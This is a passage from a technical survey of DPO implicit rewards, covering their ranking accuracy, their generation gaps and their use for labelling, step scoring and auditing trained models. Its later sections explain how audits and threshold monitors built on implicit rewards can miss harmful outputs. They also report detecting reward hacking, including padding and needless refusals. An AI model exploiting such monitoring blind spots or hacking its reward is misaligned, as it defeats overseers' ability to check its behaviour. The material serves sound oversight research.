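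In a network with 15 points and one Hamiltonian cycle, there are about 1.3 trillion ways to order the points, and 30 of them trace the cycle, since the route can start at any point and go in either direction. A reference model that chose orderings at random would write a correct one about once in 44 billion attempts. With δ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, training could make each correct ordering 148 times as probable as each incorrect one. The implicit reward would then rank every correct ordering above every incorrect one, but the model would still write a correct route only about once in 290 million attempts.

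In this example, the likelihood ranking would also be perfect, because each correct route is more likely than any single incorrect one. But there are so many incorrect routes that they make up nearly all of the output.

The factor e^(δ/β) can be very large when β is small, so the bound isn't always restrictive. But the factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, and any δ above zero is enough for perfect ranking accuracy. If the reference model's chance of success shrinks faster than any inverse power of the prompt's length, the policy's chance can too. The theorem establishes only that such a policy can exist, while the experiment shows that training can produce a policy that ranks accurately but fails at generation.

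### Whether implicit rewards suffer because writing is harder than judging

The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment challenged a popular explanation for the weaknesses of implicit rewards. An explicit reward model only scores responses, whereas an implicit reward comes from a model that also writes them. If writing good responses is harder than recognizing them, the implicit reward might be less accurate because its model must learn the harder task.

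*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of this argument. It first proves that DPO and training through a separate reward model would produce the same policy if optimization were perfect and the reward model and the policy could express the same set of rewards.

Swamy and colleagues found that training a policy with an explicit reward model worked better than training it directly on preference data. They compared the two methods on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using the same preference data and the DPO loss for both. In the reward-model method, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new training pair. When both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, the reward-model method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the preference data or only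 a fraction.

Their explanation is that a simple rule may be enough to judge a summary, and an explicit reward model can learn that rule from limited data. The second stage then only has to search policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas direct training searches all policies. Learning an implicit reward, by contrast, amounts to learning to write, because its token-by-token scores already specify which token should come next for the whole response to score well.

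Several results fit this account. On held-out pairs, explicit reward models were the most accurate, rewards based on the policy's log-probability alone came second, and DPO's implicit rewards came last. An explicit reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

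Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage of using an explicit reward model would disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. They tested this on two-word summaries, which take little planning to write, and on summaries scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. An accurate judge of ROUGE-L would need to know the human-written summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. An extra round of training with an explicit reward model improved the DPO policy by only about 1 point on two-word summaries and not at all on the ROUGE-L task.

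*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, an ICML 2025 workshop paper, also gives the difficulty of generation as a cause. It reports that fitting the DPO objective takes more model capacity, and that large vocabularies with many rare tokens make learning inefficient. It also reports that skipping the step that turns token scores into log-probabilities makes the implicit reward more effective. But the scores then no longer come from a probability distribution over responses, so the reward no longer measures how training changed such a distribution.

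Razin, Lin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing good responses may explain why DPO policies often do worse than policies trained with a separate reward model, but they deny that it explains why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately than explicit reward models. Their model's implicit reward ranked Hamiltonian cycles slightly more accurately than an explicit reward model did, even though the model hadn't learned to write any, so accurate ranking can't require being able to write the responses. They attribute the lower accuracy to the implicit reward's sensitivity to exact wording.

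The experiment refutes the claim that a model must learn to generate responses before its implicit reward can distinguish good ones from bad. It is weaker evidence about ordinary writing, because a single bad step shows that a route is wrong, while the quality of a summary rarely depends on one wrong token.

The tests by Swamy and colleagues don't settle the question either, because on their two special tasks they measured the win rates and scores of trained policies, not the accuracy of implicit rewards. It would help to know whether the accuracy gap between implicit and explicit rewards also disappears on two-word summaries. If wording is the main problem, the gap should remain, since two short summaries can mean the same thing without sharing a word.

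Swamy and colleagues also found that a DPO policy's output improved when they drew several samples from it and used a DPO model's implicit reward to choose among them. The implicit reward therefore contained some information about quality that ordinary sampling didn't fully reflect.

### When likelihood accuracy and win rate part ways

The policy's likelihood seems a better guide to output than the implicit reward, because the model samples its responses according to that likelihood. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested how well likelihood accuracy tracks win rate by following Pythia 2.8B through a single pass of DPO training. At various points they had the model respond to 500 prompts from the training data, measured its win rate with AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge, and recorded how far its parameters had moved from their starting values.

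Early in training, likelihood accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the parameters had moved further, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving then, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the drop.

In a second experiment, they changed how much the reference model counts in the loss:

−log σ( β [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] + βγ [log π_ref(y_l) − log π_ref(y_w)] )

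Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference model. The experiments trained one model at each of nine values from 0 to 2. In the running example, where the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 and β is 0.1, the loss before training is 2.13 at γ = 0, 0.69 at γ = 1 and 0.13 at γ = 2. Training therefore pushes harder to correct the reference model's errors when γ is small, because a large γ gives those errors a low loss from the start.

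Likelihood accuracy and win rate again moved together when the reference model's influence was strong and the policy stayed close to it. When the policy moved further from the reference model, models with higher accuracy had lower win rates. Chen, Malladi and colleagues suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

Each win rate is uncertain by about four points either way because it was measured on only 500 responses. Both experiments also used one small model and one dataset. But the same pattern appeared in other models when Liu, Liu and Cohan lowered β and when Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's target margin. So even the likelihood ranking of supplied responses is an imperfect guide to what a model writes, and the ranking becomes less reliable as training moves the model further from its starting point.

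A model may not write the responses its implicit reward favours, partly because it writes from left to right. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* argues that the first tokens matter most during generation, because everything afterwards depends on them, and that training objectives like DPO's don't reflect this. Suppose a model begins a response with a certain word once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises the log-probability of each of the 200 tokens after it by 0.05. The response's log-probability rises by 10, which gives it an implicit reward of 1.0 when β is 0.1. That could easily make it more likely than a rival response, but the model will still begin with that word only once in 10,000 attempts.

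Choosing responses by their likelihood under the policy also has limits. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used beam search to find summaries with especially high likelihood under their DPO models. Keeping five candidates at each step instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell.

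## What an overseer can infer from an implicit reward

A developer or auditor might use an implicit reward to judge responses, find out what training changed, or predict what a model will write. The evidence supports the first two uses, under certain conditions, much better than it supports prediction.

### Labelling new training data

DICE, a method from Chen, Liu and colleagues, trains a DPO model on pairs chosen by the model's own length-corrected implicit reward. They ran two rounds on two models, choosing each pair from 16 responses, and compared DICE with two other methods that need no outside judge: continuing DPO on the original pairs, and prompting the model to grade its own responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

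| Method | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Model grades its own responses | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

(Before these rounds, Zephyr scored 12.7 and Llama 18.2.)

DICE did best in every round, but most of Zephyr's first-round gain depended on the length penalty. When Zephyr trained only on its own responses, its score rose to 18.9 with the penalty but only 13.3 without it. Its answers were also about a fifth longer without the penalty. Mixing in some of the original preference data added less than 0.2 points in that round.

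Chen, Liu and colleagues also found that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's choice on 69.8 per cent of 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses. An explicit reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4 per cent, and one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that implicit rewards have an advantage when the responses come from the same model. The test may exaggerate that advantage, because each pair consisted of the responses that the implicit reward had scored highest and lowest out of 16. Its scores for the two were therefore unusually far apart, and rewards tend to be more accurate on such pairs. Lin and colleagues trained a Gemma model on pairs chosen by each kind of reward and got the larger gain from the explicit one.

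Even on these pairs, three in ten labels disagreed with GPT-4o. Such errors can build up, because the second round's reward measures the change that the first round's labels produced. If the first round's labels wrongly favour long answers, the second round's reward will tend to favour them too. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds, and they warn that a poor initial reward can make the process collapse.

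### Choosing which preference pairs to train on

Implicit rewards can also help developers choose which labeled pairs to train on. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B and its reference model to compute the reward margin of every pair in four datasets. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins and used them to train a different model, Tülu 3 8B, with DPO. The table again shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where Tülu 3 8B scored 2.6 before DPO.

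| Dataset | Tenth with the smallest margins | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the selected tenth matched or beat training on the full dataset every time. But a random tenth came within 1.3 points of the full dataset or beat it, so the datasets can be cut this far mostly because they are larger than necessary. Selecting by reward margin added about one point over random selection. Selection helped more when Qi and colleagues trained explicit reward models, which scored 1.3 to 4 points higher on RewardBench with the selected pairs than with random ones. But on three of the four datasets, reward models trained on all the pairs scored higher still.

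Qi and colleagues' procedure probably selects pairs where the implicit reward disagrees with the label, rather than the borderline cases they describe, where the two responses are hard to tell apart. It sorts margins by signed value, starting with the most negative, and a negative margin means that the implicit reward contradicts the label. In the experiments on β, DPO models' implicit rewards contradicted more than a fifth of UltraFeedback's held-out labels. If the selecting model's implicit reward contradicts even a tenth of the labels, the selected tenth contains only pairs with negative margins and leaves out any borderline pairs that the model ranks correctly.

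Such pairs could be valuable corrections or labelling mistakes, and the margin alone can't distinguish them. In contrast to Qi and colleagues' finding, *FocalPO* got better results by giving less weight to pairs that the model in training misranked. Both findings can be true, because Qi and colleagues measured difficulty with a separate, already trained model. They acknowledge that the selected data may inherit that model's biases.

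### Scoring the steps of a solution

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is too:

r̂(x, y) = Σ_t β log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. Each term is a score for one token, and adding the terms for one step of a mathematical solution gives a score for that step. Developers would otherwise need expensive labels for individual steps.

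Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues worked out what a token's score means if the policy is optimal:

token score = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

where r_t is the reward for the token itself and V_t is the value of the unfinished response at that point: how much reward the best policy can still expect, allowing for the KL penalty. The score therefore measures how much a token improves or damages the response's prospects. When the scores are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the starting value, which is the same for every response to the prompt.

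They illustrated this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, in which they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The DPO model's token scores picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere. They present this example as a qualitative sign that the model can locate errors, but it does not show how often the model would succeed.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proved a related result about unfinished responses. Add up the token scores so far and call the sum q_t. Then

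q_t = β log (average of exp(r̂(x, y) / β))

where the average covers all the ways the reference model might finish the response. This holds for any policy and reference model. It therefore concerns the implicit reward the finished response would get, and links q_t to correctness only if the implicit reward tracks correctness.

The average is also optimistic when β is small. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to finish a solution with an implicit reward of 1 or −1. The plain average is 0, but q_t is 0.97 when β is 0.05, the value used in the experiments. A solution that has gone wrong can therefore keep a high score as long as the reference model has a reasonable chance of recovering.

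Yuan, Li and colleagues trained several log-ratio models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. They then used these models to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by three other models. A single solution was correct 39.1 per cent of the time on average. Picking with the DPO model raised this to 50.4 per cent, while picking with their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by generating many continuations, raised it to 47.8 per cent. Math-Shepherd also needed about 39 times as much computation as the log-ratio model that needed the least.

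Much of the gain required no reward training. Scoring solutions by their likelihood under the untrained starting model gave 45.8 per cent. Dropping the reference model when scoring with the trained model hardly changed the results, unlike on RewardBench. The log-ratio form may therefore matter less for choosing among solutions to the same problem than the theory suggests.

### Step scores in reinforcement learning

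Choosing among finished solutions doesn't change the model that wrote them, but reinforcement learning on step scores does, so errors in the scores can affect later output. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method meant to limit this problem, which uses a separate language model as the judge. The policy writes solutions and a program checks the answers. The judge's log-ratio is trained on the results, then used to score tokens for the policy's next update. These log-ratios measure how the judge has changed, so they are not evidence about what training did to the policy.

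After 240 training steps from the same 7-billion-parameter model, PRIME averaged 41.0 per cent on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9 per cent for training on the answer check alone. Updating the judge was essential. When Cui and colleagues trained a judge in advance and then froze it, its accuracy started high but fell as the policy changed, whereas judges that kept training on the policy's new solutions became more accurate.

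Gao and colleagues, who argue that whole-solution labels barely constrain step scores, later ran a broader comparison. The table gives average success rates on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows results for their method, which trains the log-ratio at every point in a solution.

| Model | Answer check only | With DPO token scores | PRIME | With scores trained at every point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
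| Qwen3 0.6B | 14.5 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.5 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

DPO token scores and PRIME each helped two models and hurt two. PRIME's largest gain here was 0.9 points, much less than the 4.1 points in its original evaluation, though the models and training settings differ. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one way such scores do harm, in which adding up imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and the policy learns to produce steps that score higher than they should.

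Others have extended the decomposition beyond mathematics. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) applies it to machine translation. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies it to the actions of AI agents, using the policy's previous version as the reference model.

### Finding what training promoted

An overseer can use the implicit reward to learn what training changed, even if it is a poor measure of response quality. The log-ratio between two checkpoints gives the exact change in log-probability for any text the overseer scores. The main difficulty is deciding which texts to score.

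A sensible start is to sample responses from both the original and the trained model. Among the trained model's responses, those with the highest log-ratios show what training promoted most. The overseer needs the original model's responses to find what training suppressed, because the trained model may no longer produce it. The overseer can then sort both sets into types, such as refusals and non-refusals, and compare how common each type is. In the experiment where safety training backfired, this comparison would have revealed the fall in refusals.

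Log-ratios can also reveal changes in behaviour too rare to sample. An overseer needs about 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 event even once. If training raises a dangerous reply's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, sampling will almost certainly miss it, but an overseer who thinks to score that reply will see a large log-ratio of 6.9. This could serve as an early warning if training will continue.

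In the early 2024 Interconnects essay *Why reward models are key for alignment*, Lambert makes a broader case for reward models as auditing tools. An auditor can give a reward model any two texts and see which scores higher, which makes it easy to build fixed tests for bias or particular viewpoints. Testing a chat model for the same things means writing prompts and interpreting long answers. Lambert also argues that access to intermediate products of training helps accountability because it shows the specific notion of reward behind a model instead of a vague appeal to human preferences.

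For DPO models, an audit like this could test whether training taught an assistant to favour its developer's products. The auditor would write several hundred pairs of recommendations that differ only in the product's name, then compare their log-ratios. If the developer's product had the higher log-ratio in about half the pairs, there would be little evidence of a systematic shift. If it did in 90 per cent, training very probably shifted the model towards it. Likelihoods alone couldn't show this, because the original model might already have assigned a famous product name a higher probability. The test would not show how often the assistant recommends the product. The auditor should also repeat it with several phrasings, because implicit rewards are sensitive to exact wording.

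Lambert acknowledges that DPO models are more awkward to audit than explicit reward models because the auditor needs the reference model. But explicit reward models can also give puzzling scores. Lambert used one to score a sentence as words were added. "I love to walk" got −0.385, "I love to walk the dog" got 2.305, and adding a comma and "what" lowered the score to −0.201, for no clear reason. Most reward models learn only from complete responses, so scores for fragments are a poor basis for an audit.

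### Recovering a reward from behaviour

The log-ratio measures how much training changed the probability of a response, whatever method the developer used. An auditor needs further assumptions to treat it as the reward that training maximized. Multiplying the log-ratio by β recovers that reward, up to a constant for each prompt, only if the policy is optimal for the KL-regularized objective. Reinforcement learning often stops short of that optimum. Some developers also leave out the KL penalty, as Cui and colleagues did, so there is no β to multiply by. Reinforcement learning also rewards only the responses that the policy tries, so if the policy never writes a high-reward response during training, that response's log-ratio reflects only the side effects of other updates.

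Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) proposed using it to audit language models. Its method treats a trained model's outputs as expert demonstrations and looks for a reward function that scores them well above alternatives.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model with its baseline instead. For each prompt, it takes one response from the trained model and several from the baseline, and trains a separate network to score the trained model's response highest. This needs only samples from the two models, not their probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the optimal score is the log-ratio plus an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the method estimates an implicit reward without computing one directly. Because the network scores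 the whole response at once, it may handle paraphrases better than a true log-ratio, but its scores don't exactly record what changed.

Any policy is optimal for the reward that its own log-ratio defines, so a recovered reward needs checking against something else. Beigi and colleagues used two checks:

- They compared the recovered rewards with the known rewards used in training. The correlation was at least 0.89 in every configuration.
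- They trained new policies on the recovered rewards and compared their responses with the original models'. The win rates were within 2 percentage points of 50 per cent.

The correlation is the more direct evidence, but the auditor can compute it only if the true reward is already known. Retraining can work without the true reward, but a win rate near 50 per cent shows only that the two policies' responses are about equally good on average. The policies could still differ completely on a few rare and dangerous prompts without moving that average. Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards can produce the same policy and aim only for one that faithfully explains the change.

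They then used the recovered reward to look for reward hacking, where a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in its reward. They wrote the reward as a sum of contributions from individual features, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features of which only a few are active at once. They flagged features that contributed unusually strongly to known examples of hacking. These features identified hacked responses with more than 90 per cent precision in tests covering over-optimization of an artificial reward, padding with extra words, and needless refusals. Since the method starts from known examples, the results don't show that it would find a kind of hacking nobody had noticed.

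### Why a low reward doesn't mean a response is unlikely

To forecast a policy's output from its implicit reward, an overseer has to divide the reward by β and add the reference model's log-probability. This reverses the calculation that produced the reward and recovers the policy's log-probability, which anyone who can compute the reward already has. Using the reward alone loses some of that information.

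Suppose a prompt has one harmful reply and six possible refusals, and β is 1:

| Reply | Probability before training | Probability after training | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 0.99 | 0.20 | −1.60 |
| Each refusal | 0.0017 | 0.133 | 4.38 |

The rewards differ by 6, so under the Bradley-Terry model 99.7 per cent of judges would prefer a refusal to the harmful reply. The harmful reply is still the most likely single output, and one user in five would receive it.

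A negative reward limits how probable a response can be, but the limit depends on β. Here, a reward of −1.60 means the response has a probability of at most 0.20. If β were 0.1, the same reward would mean a probability of at most about one in nine million. An overseer who doesn't know β can't tell which limit applies.

A monitor that flags only strongly negative rewards would also miss failures that training caused or left unchanged. If a model learns from mislabelled data to give dangerous advice, training makes that advice more probable, so it gets a high implicit reward. This is why the toy policy trained on reversed labels still had a positive average reward on its own responses. Bad behaviour that was already common in the reference model and that training did not change has a reward near zero.

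How well a model judges solutions doesn't predict how well it solves problems either. Yuan, Li and colleagues had their log-ratio models solve mathematics problems themselves. The starting model solved 45.2 per cent. The DPO version, which was the best at choosing among other models' solutions, solved 25.8 per cent. The KTO version, trained on responses individually labelled good or bad, was the worst judge but the only one to improve on the starting model, solving 46.6 per cent.

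### Why one alarm threshold doesn't work for every prompt

An implicit reward omits β log Z(x), a term of the true reward that differs between prompts. The same score can therefore correspond to different true rewards on different prompts, even when the policy is optimal and the true reward is perfectly accurate. In the next table, β is 1 and the harmful response always has a true reward of −2.

| Prompt | Response | True reward | Probability before training | Probability after training | Implicit reward |
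|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | −2 | 0.10 | 0.002 | −3.90 |
| A | Acceptable | 2 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.10 |
| B | Harmful | −2 | 0.90 | 0.14 | −1.85 |
| B | Acceptable | 2 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 2.15 |
| C | Harmful | −2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| C | Even worse | −4 | 0.50 | 0.12 | −1.43 |

An alarm that flags implicit rewards below −3 would catch the harmful response to prompt A, which the model almost never writes, but miss the harmful responses to prompts B and C, which it writes 14 and 88 per cent of the time. Any threshold high enough to catch the harmful response to prompt C would also flag the acceptable response to prompt A, which has a lower implicit reward.

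Preference pairs never compare responses to different prompts, so more computation can't recover the missing term. The rewards that Beigi and colleagues recover have the same limitation, because their network also learns only from comparisons within a prompt.

Margins between responses to the same prompt avoid the problem because the missing term cancels, so Qi and colleagues could sort pairs from different prompts by margin. An overseer could also score each response against a standard refusal of the same request. In the table, the harmful response is 4 below the acceptable one for both A and B, although the implicit rewards themselves differ. But the margin measures how strongly judges would prefer one response to the other. It is the same for A and B even though the model is about 70 times as likely to write the harmful response to B as to A.

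### What an outside auditor needs

Different kinds of access support different conclusions:

| Access | What the auditor can do with it | What remains possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint from which preference training started | Separate the effects of preference training from what the model already did | Measure the trained model's likelihoods and behaviour, but not what changed |
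| Both models' token probabilities for texts the auditor supplies | Compute exact log-ratios, including for very rare responses | Estimate a reward from samples, as in *IR³* |
| Samples from both models | Measure how common a behaviour was before and after training | Rank supplied texts, with little evidence about output |
| The training method and β | Convert log-ratios into rewards and judge whether that interpretation is justified | Compare log-ratios as a record of change |

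An auditor needs the correct reference checkpoint, because a substitute can reduce the reward's accuracy to chance. The auditor also needs token probabilities for texts they supply themselves. If a service reveals probabilities only for the words it generates, or only for the few most likely words at each step, the auditor can't score a response that the model rarely writes.

Samples should come from the model as people use it. A system prompt, a filter or a lower sampling temperature (which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens) can make the output differ from what you would expect from the bare model's probabilities. An auditor with only a chat interface can count how often a deployed model gives harmful answers, but needs access to the checkpoint from before preference training to find out whether that training caused them.
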